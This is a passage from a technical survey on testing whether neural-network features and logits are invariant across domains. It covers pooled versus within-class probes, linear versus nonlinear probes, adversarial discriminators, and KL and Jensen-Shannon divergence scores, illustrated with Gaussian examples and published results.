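AUROC corrects for domains of unequal size, but not for differences in their mix of classes. On the Waterbirds training set, the true class alone predicts the background with an AUROC of 91.8%. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) trained probes to tell two collections of skin-lesion images apart using 16 features from a network explicitly trained to make the collections indistinguishable. One collection was about 2.2 times as large as the other, so Tran used AUROC, and got values between 0.72 and 0.81. The features evidently still distinguish the collections. But the probes pooled all the diagnoses, so if the mix of diagnoses differs between the collections, part of that AUROC may come from the diagnosis and not from the camera or clinic.

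Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, trained pooled and within-class probes on FMoW, with the year of each satellite image as its domain. Their network uses 512 "content" features to predict land use, and training makes the year hard to predict from them. Another 128 "style" features are trained to predict the year. The researchers sampled up to 4,096 images from each of 11 years, trained linear probes on 80% of them and tested the probes on the rest.

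The within-class probes used only classes with at least 20 sampled images in each of at least three years. Across five training runs, an average of 46.8 of the 62 classes qualified. Always guessing the most common year within a class was right 18.8% of the time.

| Accuracy at predicting the year | Content features | Style features |
|---|---|---|
| All classes pooled | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Within each class | 41.3% | 56.8% |

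Even within a class, the content features predict the year more than twice as accurately as the majority guess. They are therefore not class-conditionally invariant, even though they were trained not to reveal the year. Holding the class fixed also doubles the gap in year-prediction accuracy between the two sets of features, from 7.4 to 15.5 percentage points. Both sets predict land use almost equally well (96.5% and 95.9%), so class information could have helped both pooled probes predict the year, making the two sets look more alike than they are.

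The within-class probes choose among a different set of years and have much less training data, with fewer than 800 images per class on average, so the fall from 56.2% to 41.3% does not isolate the contribution of the class. Overfitting probably lowers accuracy more with 512 features than with 128, which could also explain some of the larger gap.

The network was almost certainly trained on the images used to test the probes. Its accuracy on new images from the same years was about 59%, far below the 96.5% that a linear probe for land use reached on the content features. The year probes might also do worse on new images.

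### When the classes swap places

Instead of training a probe for each class, a researcher can weight the examples so that every combination of class and domain counts equally. The class then gives no information about the domain, and one pooled probe avoids the problem on Waterbirds. But a pooled probe can still make the opposite error and fail to detect any difference between domains that differ completely.

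Suppose half the patches at each of two hospitals are tumour, and let the margin be the tumour logit minus the healthy logit. At hospital A, the margin follows N(2, 1) for tumour patches and N(−2, 1) for healthy ones. At hospital B, the two distributions are swapped. With the classes pooled, the margin has the same distribution at both hospitals, an equal mixture of the two, so no probe can predict the hospital from it with better than 50% accuracy. Yet the classifier is right for 97.7% of patches at A and only 2.3% at B.

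A within-class probe detects this. Among tumour patches alone, the two hospitals' margins are four standard deviations apart, so the probe can predict the hospital with 97.7% accuracy.

This is an extreme case of the label-flipping features described in the first section, and a training method that matches pooled distributions can produce it. Such a method typically uses class labels from the source domain but none from the target domain, where the classifier will be used, so it can meet its objective by mapping the target's healthy patches to the same features as the source's tumours. Wu and colleagues cite examples by Zhao and colleagues and by Johansson and colleagues in which this makes the classifier worse than random guessing in the target domain.

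The missing labels also make the error hard to detect, because a within-class probe needs true labels in both domains. The classifier's predictions cannot replace them. In the example, the patches the classifier labels as tumour are mostly real tumours at A and mostly healthy tissue at B, but their margins have the same distribution, so a probe restricted to these patches would again perform at chance.

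Wu and colleagues propose a partial solution for when several labelled source domains are available. They first learn features that are class-conditionally invariant across those sources. A classifier built on these features can then serve as a reference for detecting when another method has failed in the target domain, even without labels there. Their own method, JointDIP, also uses the features during training to make swapped classes less likely. Both uses assume that the features remain class-conditionally invariant in the target domain, and confirming this requires target labels.

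## Domain information that a linear probe misses

Most of the probes so far have been logistic regressions, which can separate two domains only with a flat boundary. If the domains differ in a way that a flat boundary can't capture, a logistic regression can perform at chance while another kind of probe predicts the domain well.

### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose a single logit follows N(0, 1) at hospital A and N(0, 9) at hospital B. The mean is 0 at both, but the standard deviation is three times as large at B. With equal numbers of examples from each hospital, logistic regression fits a weight and a cut-off that are both close to 0. About half of each hospital's logits fall on each side of that cut-off, so the accuracy is about 50%.

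A rule based on the absolute value does much better. The two densities cross at ±1.57, so the rule predicts A between those points and B outside them. It is right for 88% of A's examples and 60% of B's, or 74% overall. The total variation distance is 0.48, more than the 0.38 for two hospitals whose means are one standard deviation apart.

Adding v² as a second input to the logistic regression solves the problem here. The log of the density ratio is (4/9)v² − log 3, so the regression can then represent the best rule exactly.

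Real logits could plausibly behave like this. Suppose half the patches at each hospital are tumour. At A, the margin between the tumour and healthy logits follows N(2, 1) for tumour patches and N(−2, 1) for healthy ones. The classifier is less confident at B, where the margin follows N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1). With the classes pooled, the mean margin is 0 at both hospitals, so a linear probe stays at 50%. A rule based on the margin's absolute value reaches 69%, and so does a linear probe that uses only tumour patches. Poorer class separation at an unfamiliar hospital therefore raises a pooled linear probe's accuracy only if it also shifts the mean margin.

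*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a chosen concept from a network's features, proves in general that no linear predictor of the domain can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, if and only if the features have the same mean in every domain. The result applies to logistic regression because its log loss is convex.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor gives each example a score a · v + c. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a domain is at least the loss at that domain's average score:

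E[loss(a · v + c, d)] ≥ E[loss(a · E[v | d] + c, d)].

If the domain means are equal, E[v | d] is the same vector for every d, so the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction. The linear predictor's loss can't be lower than that.

For the converse, take two equally large domains with means μ_A and μ_B. At the constant prediction of 50%, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the weights a is (μ_A − μ_B)/4, up to sign. If the means differ, the gradient is nonzero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss and the constant prediction is not optimal.

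A linear rule can still beat chance on accuracy, because the theorem is only about loss. In the first example, moving the cut-off from 0 to 1.57 identifies the domain correctly for 94% of A's examples and 30% of B's, or 62% overall. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because the rule doesn't reduce the log loss. The difference between the domains could still matter in practice. If the logit were a tumour score and 1.57 the diagnostic threshold, the classifier would flag 6% of patches at hospital A and 30% at hospital B, while a logistic regression would predict the hospital no better than chance.

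### How much nonlinear probes add

The gap between linear and nonlinear probes should be largest when a method has deliberately equalized the means. *LEACE* gives a formula that does this with the smallest possible average change to the features. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to features that four pretrained vision networks extracted from face photographs. They removed attributes such as high cheekbones, then tried to predict the removed attribute from the altered features. These attributes are not domains, but the probing problem is the same.

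| Probe | AUROC for the removed attribute |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, on the data used to equalize the means | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression, on new faces | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network, on new faces | 0.86–0.90 |

The ranges cover the four networks, each averaged over 85 pairs of attributes. The 0.50 in the first row follows from the theorem, so it is evidence only that the researchers applied the formula correctly. Similarly, for any training method that penalizes differences between domain means, chance accuracy from a linear probe confirms that the penalty worked, but not that the domains have become indistinguishable.

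He and colleagues found a similar gap in chest X-rays after removing information about whether the patient had a chest tube. Among images with the same diagnosis, logistic regression predicted whether a tube was present with an AUROC of 0.61. The better of logistic regression and a small neural network, chosen on validation data, reached 0.77.

A nonlinear probe may add little after ordinary training, which does not equalize the means. In *HypCBC*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2026) compared a linear classifier with a two-layer neural network as domain probes on three medical datasets. They passed features from a frozen pretrained network through a small trained layer and predicted the domain from its 2 to 128 outputs.

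The neural network's domain AUROC was only marginally higher than the linear probe's on Camelyon17, whose domains are five hospitals, and on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photographs whose domains are three groups of skin tones. The gap was larger for retinal photographs from four collections. The paper plots these values but does not list them. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that staining and skin tone mostly affect texture, which a linear probe can pick up, whereas the retinal collections differ in more complicated ways because they used different cameras and grading protocols.

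With both probes, the domain was hardest to predict from two outputs and became easier to predict as the number of outputs grew, so the linear probe was enough to rank these models. However, it understated how much domain information they contained. The nonlinear probe may have understated it too, since it was a single small network with a fixed training schedule.

Nearest neighbours provide another nonlinear check. Di Salvo and colleagues computed the entropy of the hospital labels among each training patch's 15 nearest neighbours, using their final method's two-dimensional features on Camelyon17. The average was 0.731, which they interpret as evidence that the hospitals are well mixed. However, given the sizes of the three training hospitals, complete mixing would produce about 0.97 with natural logarithms. Neighbouring patches therefore still come from the same hospital more often than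 they would by chance. This may be partly because some neighbours come from the same slide.

### Fresh probes and training discriminators

Adversarial methods such as DANN already contain a domain classifier, the discriminator, which is often nonlinear. If its accuracy falls to chance during training, that is weak evidence that the features no longer reveal the domain, because the features and the discriminator change together.

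Each step of adversarial training updates the discriminator to predict the domain better from the current features, and changes the features so that the current discriminator predicts it worse. Removing the domain information would make those predictions worse, but so would moving it to a direction that the discriminator's current weights do not use. By the time the discriminator has adapted, the features have changed again. Chance accuracy can therefore mean either that the information is gone or that the discriminator has not yet adapted to the latest features. A fresh probe avoids this problem because it trains on frozen features.

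Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured the difference. They trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. For each network, they trained a discriminator to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age group from the network's features. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the discriminator, on the same tweets. Each attribute had two equally common values, so chance accuracy was 50%.

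| Task and attribute | Discriminator's distance from 50% (points) | Fresh classifier | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 1.0 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| Mention, race | 3.9 | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Mention, gender | 0.5 | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| Mention, age | 0.4 | 57.3% | 59.4% |

In the first row, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0%, seven points below the fresh classifier's. The standard error is about half a point with 10,000 test tweets. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the fresh classifier was even more accurate, at 59.7%. The gender result is perhaps the most striking, because the discriminator was within half a point of chance, yet adversarial training had lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

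The attribute could also be predicted from the network's representations of its training tweets. Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh classifiers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, and the accuracies were still between 58% and 64%. The remaining information therefore can't be explained by overfitting, in which the network would have learned to hide the attribute only in its training tweets.

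They also tried wider discriminators, discriminators with more influence on the features, and several discriminators at once. Using five discriminators reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy for sentiment and race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network failed to learn its main task. Some of these changes helped in some settings, but none removed the information completely.

In Tran's more recent skin-lesion study, all 13 networks were trained with a discriminator between the two image collections, and some also had an extra penalty meant to separate information about the lesion from information about its context. Among the fresh probes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine had average AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75, depending on the strength of the extra penalty, while a random forest, which is nonlinear, reached 0.80 to 0.81. A stronger penalty did not reliably make the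 collections harder to tell apart.

Tran does not report how well the discriminator did, so the study does not repeat Elazar and Goldberg's comparison. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.998 on an ordinary network's features, but that network had a different architecture and 2,048 features instead of 16, so the study also can't show how much information the adversarial training removed.

Tran mainly asked whether a monitoring system could use the 16 features to flag images from the second collection as unfamiliar. Such systems usually score how far an image lies from the training data. Distance to the nearest class centre had an AUROC of 0.40, and distances to nearest neighbours had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.42. These values are below 0.5 because images from the second collection tended to lie closer to the class centres than new images from the first collection did.

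Tran's score based on kernel density estimates, which build a smooth density from a set of samples, also failed, with an AUROC of 0.42. The score estimates a density for each diagnosis in the first collection and measures how improbable an image is under the best-fitting one. It doesn't use the density of the second collection, so its failure doesn't show that methods that compare the two collections' densities, such as logit KL divergence, would also fail.

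In the example with N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), suppose a monitoring system estimates the density at hospital B, which has the wider spread, and flags logits that are improbable under it. Examples from A cluster around 0, where B's density is highest, so they look more typical of B than B's own examples do. The AUROC for detecting A is only 0.20, compared with 0.80 when the system uses the ratio of the two densities.

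### Can a probe be too strong?

Researchers who probe language models have often worried about the opposite problem, that a powerful probe might succeed by learning the task itself and using the representation for little more than identifying the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their main task was to predict a word's part of speech from features of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The features cannot encode this arbitrary assignment, so a probe can learn it only by memorizing each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

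| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. A suitable penalty on the weights or fewer training examples could also improve selectivity, but dropout (randomly switching off inputs and hidden units during training) and early stopping did not reliably improve it.

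Control tasks are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports each probe's AUROC minus that of a control probe with the same architecture. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so the control probe can predict them only from position.

The same idea would work for domains. A researcher could shuffle the domain labels within each class and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. Because each class keeps its mix of domains, the control probe can still use the class to predict the domain. The difference in AUROC between the real probe and the control would reflect domain information beyond what the class provides.

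Memorization is less of a concern for domain probes if the training and test sets share no slides. Hewitt and Liang's control task is learnable because the same words occur in its training and test sets. The counterpart in pathology, which assigns each slide a random hospital label, would be impossible to learn if every test slide were new.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that low selectivity can be misleading as a sign of a probe's quality, since a sufficiently strong probe should be able to learn a random task whatever representation it receives. The probe introduced in that paper had low selectivity, scoring 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one.

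Another approach is to measure how much effort the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits required to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. One way to compute this is to send the labels in batches. The first batch costs log₂ K bits per label for K domains. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its probabilities to encode the next batch, and repeat. The total is

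L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ_t Σ_{i in batch t} log₂ p_t(d_i | v_i),

where n₁ is the size of the first batch, the sum starts at the second batch, and p_t is the probe trained on all batches before t. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early batches poorly and pays for it in bits. Two sets of features can therefore allow the same final accuracy but have different description lengths if the domain is easier to learn from one of them.

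### Which probe to use for an invariance claim

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the features and a label. For domains, the relevant bound is

mutual information ≥ entropy of D − expected log loss of the probe.

The bound holds for every probe, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. In the equal-means example, the domain's entropy and the best linear probe's loss are both 1 bit, so the lower bound is zero. Adding v² as an input raises the bound to about 0.27 bits, which is the true mutual information.

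This argument is particularly strong for claims of invariance. If the features are independent of the domain, no probe can beat chance, so a single probe that does so on properly held-out data refutes the claim, however complicated the probe is. The strongest available probe is therefore the relevant one. A probe's complexity is a concern when the claim is that a representation encodes grammar, because the probe may have learned most of the grammar itself.

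Strict independence may be more than anyone needs. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if every input has its own distinct representation, the representation contains all the information in the input. By that standard, an ordinary image network with different features for every image has lost no information about the hospital, although much of it may be very hard to extract. A linear probe and description length both indicate how accessible the information is, which can matter more to someone who will only train a new linear layer on the features. It makes sense to report both alongside the strongest probe's result, without calling a low linear-probe score invariance.

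A reasonable set of probes includes logistic regression, logistic regression with squares and products of the features, a random forest, and neural networks of several sizes. Each needs enough training data and regularization tuned on validation examples, since a badly fitted neural network can do worse than a linear probe. The researcher should choose the best probe on the validation set and use the test set only once, because the highest of many test scores is probably partly luck.

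The criterion for selecting a probe also matters. He et al. wanted the probe that best detected a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, but some of their validation groups were too small to measure this. They selected probes by pooled AUROC instead, which sometimes favoured logistic regression over a neural network. For two of their three pretrained networks, the selected probes had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.65 within diagnoses, while always using the neural-network probe would have given 0.72 and 0.73.

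If every probe's accuracy is near chance, the researcher can check the probes' sensitivity by adding a known difference, such as by stretching one domain's features by 10% around their mean. Probes that miss this change would probably also miss a natural difference of the same kind and size. Probes that detect it could still miss other forms of dependence. *LEACE* notes that features could in principle contain encrypted information that no practical probe could recover.

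## KL divergence between the logit distributions of two domains

Logit KL divergence measures how much the distribution of a classifier's logits in one domain differs from that in another. Unlike a pooled probe, it compares the domains separately within each class. The definition assumes the distributions are known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them from samples.

### The average log-likelihood ratio

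Let p and q be the densities of the logits for tumour patches at hospitals A and B. The KL divergence of A from B is

KL(A ‖ B) = ∫ p(z) log( p(z) / q(z) ) dz.

The logarithm inside the integral is a patch's log-likelihood ratio. It is positive if the patch's logits are more probable at A than at B, and negative if they are less probable. KL(A ‖ B) is the average of this log ratio over A's patches, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

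If the two hospitals supply the same number of patches, the log-likelihood ratio equals the log-odds an ideal probe would assign to A. KL divergence therefore measures how strongly, on average, the evidence favours the correct hospital, while accuracy measures only how often it does.

In the earlier example of a single logit v that follows N(0, 1) at A and N(1, 1) at B, the log-likelihood ratio is 0.5 − v. Since v averages 0 at A, KL(A ‖ B) is 0.5. Over ten independent patches from A, the log-likelihood ratios would add up to 5 on average, or odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of A.

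KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It can therefore detect differences that a linear probe misses, such as equal means with different spreads. Multiplying every logit at both hospitals by the same constant doesn't change the divergence, so a network can't score better just by having small logits, as it can when the probe is a penalized logistic regression.

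KL divergence is not a true distance. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that it depends on the order of the two distributions and violates the triangle inequality. For three hospitals with logits distributed as N(0, 1), N(1, 1) and N(2, 1), the divergence is 0.5 between each neighbouring pair but 2 between the first and the last, which is more than the sum of the two steps.

For independent components, KL divergences add up. In the earlier example of 1,024 features that each differ by 0.15 standard deviations between hospitals, the total is 11.5, compared with 0.011 for a single logit with the same gap. The KL divergence between feature distributions therefore depends partly on how many features the network has.

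### The formula and what it tests

Yao and colleagues average the divergence over classes and over ordered pairs of domains:

IP_kl = 1 / (|Y| · |D|²) · Σ_y Σ_d Σ_d′ KL( P_d^y ‖ P_d′^y ).

Here |Y| is the number of classes, |D| is the number of domains, and P_d^y is the distribution of the logits for examples of class y in domain d. The sums run over every class and every ordered pair of domains, so each pair appears in both directions.

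With exact densities, the score is zero if and only if the logits have the same distribution in every domain within each class, which is class-conditional invariance. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a different pairwise measure, the mutual information between the representation and the domain given the class. If this mutual information is zero for every pair of domains, class-conditional invariance holds across all of them.

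The score compares domains within each class, so a perfect bird classifier that ignores the background scores zero on Waterbirds. In the earlier example, where tumour and healthy patches swap places between hospitals, a pooled probe cannot detect the swap, but the divergence between the margins (tumour logit minus healthy logit) is 8 in each direction.

The formula gives every class and every pair of domains the same weight, however few examples they have. On Waterbirds, every nonzero term in the sum involves one of the two rare groups, waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

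The formula also requires every class to occur in every domain. In MetaShift, the training photographs of cats show sofas and beds, while most versions of the dog training set use other settings. Yao and colleagues do not explain how they handled the missing combinations of class and domain. For their training penalty, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use only pairs of domains that both contain the class.

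### Two Gaussian examples

For two normal distributions, the integral has a simple solution:

KL( N(μ₁, σ₁²) ‖ N(μ₂, σ₂²) ) = log(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½.

If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation, the KL divergence between them is half the squared gap between their means, measured in standard deviations. N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) therefore give 0.5 in both directions. With two domains, the average in IP_kl also includes a zero for each domain paired with itself, so the score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.25.

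For the earlier example with equal means, N(0, 1) at A and N(0, 9) at B, the two directions are

KL(A ‖ B) = log 3 + 1/18 − ½ = 0.65,

KL(B ‖ A) = −log 3 + 9/2 − ½ = 2.90,

and the score is 3.56/4 = 0.89.

The two directions of the KL divergence differ because each averages over a different domain's patches. A's density is never more than three times B's, so no patch from A can contribute more than log 3 = 1.10. A patch from B with logit v contributes its log-likelihood ratio in favour of B, (4/9)v² − 1.10, which has no upper limit. This is 2.9 for a logit of 3 and 14.9 for a logit of 6. The 4.6% of B's patches with logits beyond ±6 contribute about a third of KL(B ‖ A).

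*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) used the Gaussian formula to compare photographs from different sources one feature at a time, with all classes pooled, and summed the KL divergence in both directions. Between Amazon product photographs and webcam photographs, the average for a deep layer fell from 0.061 to 0.013 after adaptation. If the spreads were equal, the typical gap in means would have shrunk from 0.25 to 0.12 standard deviations. The test strongly favours the paper's adaptation method, which standardizes means and variances within each domain, because the Gaussian formula uses only those two quantities. Differences in the shape of the distributions could have remained.

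### Direction, tails and infinite values

The choice of direction can also matter in practice. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (Nguyen, Tran et al., 2021) recommends putting the new domain first, as in KL(new ‖ training). This divergence is large when the new domain produces representations that were very rare in training, where the classifier has had little chance to learn. It can stay small when the new domain covers only part of the training distribution.

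For instance, suppose the training hospital sees two kinds of tumour equally often, with logits distributed as N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the new hospital sees only the second kind. KL(new ‖ training) is 0.69, but KL(training ‖ new) is 8.3. The classifier was trained on every kind of tumour found at the new hospital, yet the average in IP_kl is 2.25, mostly because of KL(training ‖ new).

Nguyen and colleagues (2021) also use KL(new ‖ training) to bound a classifier's loss in the new domain:

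new loss ≤ training loss + (M/√2) · √KL(new ‖ training).

M is the largest loss a single example can have, and the divergence compares the joint distributions of representation and class. If each class has the same share in both domains, the divergence is the average of the class-conditional divergences, weighted by those shares. The bound is often loose. With M = 3, the paper's example value, and a divergence of 0.5, it allows the loss to rise by 1.5, whereas a classifier that assigns 50% to each of two classes has a total loss of only 0.69.

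KL(A ‖ B) is infinite if domain A produces logits in a region where domain B's density is zero. For example, if a logit is uniform between 0 and 2 in domain A and between 0 and 1 in domain B, KL(A ‖ B) is infinite but KL(B ‖ A) is only 0.69. A single infinite term makes the average infinite, even if the domains overlap heavily.

A few outliers can have a similar effect without making the value infinite. Suppose the logits follow N(0, 1) at both hospitals, except that 1% of B's patches come from N(15, 1), perhaps because of a scanning fault. KL(B ‖ A) is then 1.07 and KL(A ‖ B) is 0.01, so the score is 0.27. That is slightly higher than the 0.25 for N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), even though 99% of the patches carry almost no information about the hospital.

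### From KL divergence to prediction accuracy

Pinsker's inequality limits how well any probe can do when the KL divergence is small. As stated in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), it is

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

The best possible accuracy for two equally large domains is ½ + ½ TV, so it is at most ½ + ½ √(KL/2). For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), the limit is 75%, and the actual best accuracy is 69%. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), the smaller direction gives a limit of 79%, compared with an actual 74%. The larger direction gives no useful limit, because Pinsker's inequality allows perfect prediction once the divergence reaches 2. The same paper gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for such cases:

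TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)).

For a divergence of 2.90, this limits accuracy to 98.6%.

The same reasoning applies to a published IP_kl score s. With two domains, the KL divergences in the two directions average 2s, so the smaller one is at most 2s. Pinsker's inequality then gives TV ≤ √s within a class, and the bound also holds for the average over classes. LISA's score on Waterbirds is 0.134. If that value were exact, within-class probes on its logits could have an average balanced accuracy of at most 68%. ERM's score is 1.888, for which even the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives an upper bound of 99.4%.

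Low probe accuracy does not put an upper limit on the KL divergence. In the outlier example, the best probe reaches only 50.5%, and moving the outliers further away would increase the KL divergence without limit but leave that accuracy unchanged. A low exact score is therefore strong evidence that the logits reveal little about the domain within each class, but a high score could come from a few unusual examples.

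Averaged discrepancies other than KL can also change at a very different rate from probe accuracy. On PACS, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks with increasingly strong penalties on within-class differences between domains, then measured the remaining differences with one such discrepancy. The weakest penalty more than halved the discrepancy, from 0.055 to 0.026, but within-class probe accuracy only fell from 93.4% to 92.5%. A penalty a thousand times stronger reduced the discrepancy only to 0.021, while probe accuracy fell to 75.5%.

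### A bounded alternative

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(A, B) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, because neither density is more than twice their average, m. For two equally common domains, it equals the mutual information between the logits and the domain. The pairwise measure in Nguyen and colleagues (2026) is therefore an average of within-class Jensen–Shannon divergences when the domains are equally common in each class.

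| Logits at A and B | KL(A ‖ B) | KL(B ‖ A) | IP_kl score | JS | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 69% |
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) | 0.65 | 2.90 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 74% |
| N(0, 1), with 1% outliers at B | 0.01 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.003 | 50.5% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks these three cases in the same order as accuracy. It always lies between TV²/2 and TV · log 2, so it is close to zero exactly when the best accuracy is close to 50%. However, it barely changes once the distributions stop overlapping. Gaps of 8 and 80 standard deviations both give about 0.69, while their KL divergences are 32 and 3,200.

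*Domain Agnostic Conditional Invariant Predictions for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Pan and Shi, 2024) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to bound how much predictions differ between parts of the training data. Its printed version of Pinsker's inequality omits a factor of 2 because it applies the constant for total variation to ∫ |p − q|, which is twice the total variation. The paper's numerical bounds therefore need correcting before they are converted into accuracies.

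### Averaging over pairs of domains

Because IP_kl includes each domain paired with itself, it is smaller than the mean over distinct pairs. With K domains, K of the K² terms are always zero, so

IP_kl = (1 − 1/K) × mean over distinct ordered pairs.

The factor is 1/2 for two domains, 2/3 for three and 4/5 for five. If every distinct pair had a divergence of 1, the score would be 0.5 for a dataset with two hospitals and 0.8 for one with five. Multiplying a score by K/(K − 1) removes this effect, but requires knowing how many domains the calculation covered. For LISA on Camelyon17, the reported 0.723 becomes 1.08 if the calculation covered three hospitals, or 0.90 if it covered five. Even corrected scores may not be comparable across datasets, because the datasets can have different numbers of logits.

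Adding a domain can also lower the score without making any two domains more alike. Two hospitals with logit distributions N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) score 0.25. If a third hospital has the same distribution as the first, the score falls to 4 × 0.5/9 ≈ 0.22. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead sum their measure over distinct pairs and show that adding a domain never lowers this total.

The average can hide a single unusual domain too. If four hospitals are identical and a fifth differs from them by two standard deviations, the score is 8 × 2/25 = 0.64. With 19 identical hospitals and one that differs by the same amount, it is only 0.19. Reporting all the pairwise divergences, or at least the largest, would reveal the problem. A large divergence in one of FMoW's 62 classes would also have little effect on the average.

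It also helps to separate pairs of training domains from pairs that include a test domain. According to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021), training methods usually achieve invariance across the training domains but not across the training and test domains together. The paper measures class-conditional invariance with a domain classifier instead of a divergence and considers the difference between training and test data separately.

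### When logits differ but predictions do not

Adding the same constant to every logit in one domain leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make the KL divergence large. Suppose both logits have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and vary independently, and hospital B's staining raises both by 3. Each logit contributes 3²/2 = 4.5 to the KL divergence, for a total of 9 in each direction. The score is 4.5, higher than any that Yao and colleagues report for Waterbirds. A linear probe on the two logits would identify the hospital correctly for 98% of patches.

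The effect is even larger if one logit tends to fall when the other rises. For normal logits with correlation ρ and a shared shift of c, the divergence is c²/(1 + ρ). A shift of 3 therefore gives a divergence of 90 when the correlation is −0.9, compared with 9 when the logits are uncorrelated. The usual classification loss does not directly penalize such shifts, because it depends only on the probabilities, which a shared shift leaves unchanged.

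With two classes, researchers can avoid this problem by computing the KL divergence on the margin. With more classes, they can subtract one class's logit from all the others and compute the divergence on the differences. These differences and the full set of probabilities determine each other, so both give the same divergence, which is never larger than the divergence between the original logits.

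Even this version can be high when the diagnoses agree. If the margin for tumour patches follows N(4, 1) at A and N(6, 1) at B, the divergence is 2, but the classifier correctly identifies more than 99.99% of tumours at both hospitals. Only its confidence differs, which may or may not matter to the user.

Averaging the probabilities before comparing domains discards more information. Suppose the classifier assigns a tumour probability of 0.8 to every tumour patch from hospital A, but 0.7 to half of the tumour patches from hospital B and 0.9 to the other half. The averages are equal, so any divergence between them is zero, even though the probability assigned to a single tumour patch identifies its hospital.

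Several training methods use divergences between predicted class probabilities instead of logits. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) computes a separate KL divergence for each class and sums them, using only one direction because the symmetric version made little difference in its setting. *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) compares the probability of each class given the features across domains. If those probabilities agree, the IRM condition holds, but class-conditional invariance may not. According to the paper, minimizing this divergence directly can seriously damage classification, because making predictions worse within each domain can reduce the divergence. To prevent this, its method adds a term that rewards accurate predictions within each domain.

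Like total variation distance, the exact KL divergence cannot be higher for the logits than for the features. Yet Yao and colleagues report a higher score for the logits with all six methods on MetaShift. For ERM, the score is 1.205 for the logits and 0.632 for the features. If both scores cover the same images, then for each method, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

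## Estimating the logit densities from samples

The scores on MetaShift can contradict each other because they are estimates from a finite set of examples. Yao and colleagues constructed the densities with kernel density estimation. The result depends heavily on the bandwidth setting, and an unsuitable bandwidth can make the estimated KL divergence a hundred times smaller than the true value.

### From logits to a KL estimate

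A kernel density estimate places a small, smooth bump on every sample and averages the bumps. Suppose there are n samples z_1, …, z_n, each consisting of d logits. If the bumps have the shape of a normal distribution (a Gaussian kernel), the estimate is

p̂(z) = (1/n) Σ_i (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp( −‖z − z_i‖² / (2h²) ).

The bandwidth h is the standard deviation of each bump. If h is too small, the estimate has a spike at every sample and is close to zero in between. If h is too large, the estimate blurs real differences. The bandwidth matters much more than the shape of the kernel, according to the documentation for *gaussian_kde* in the Python library SciPy.

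Two common rules of thumb calculate a bandwidth from n and d:

Scott's rule: n^(−1/(d+4)),

Silverman's rule: (n(d + 2)/4)^(−1/(d+4)).

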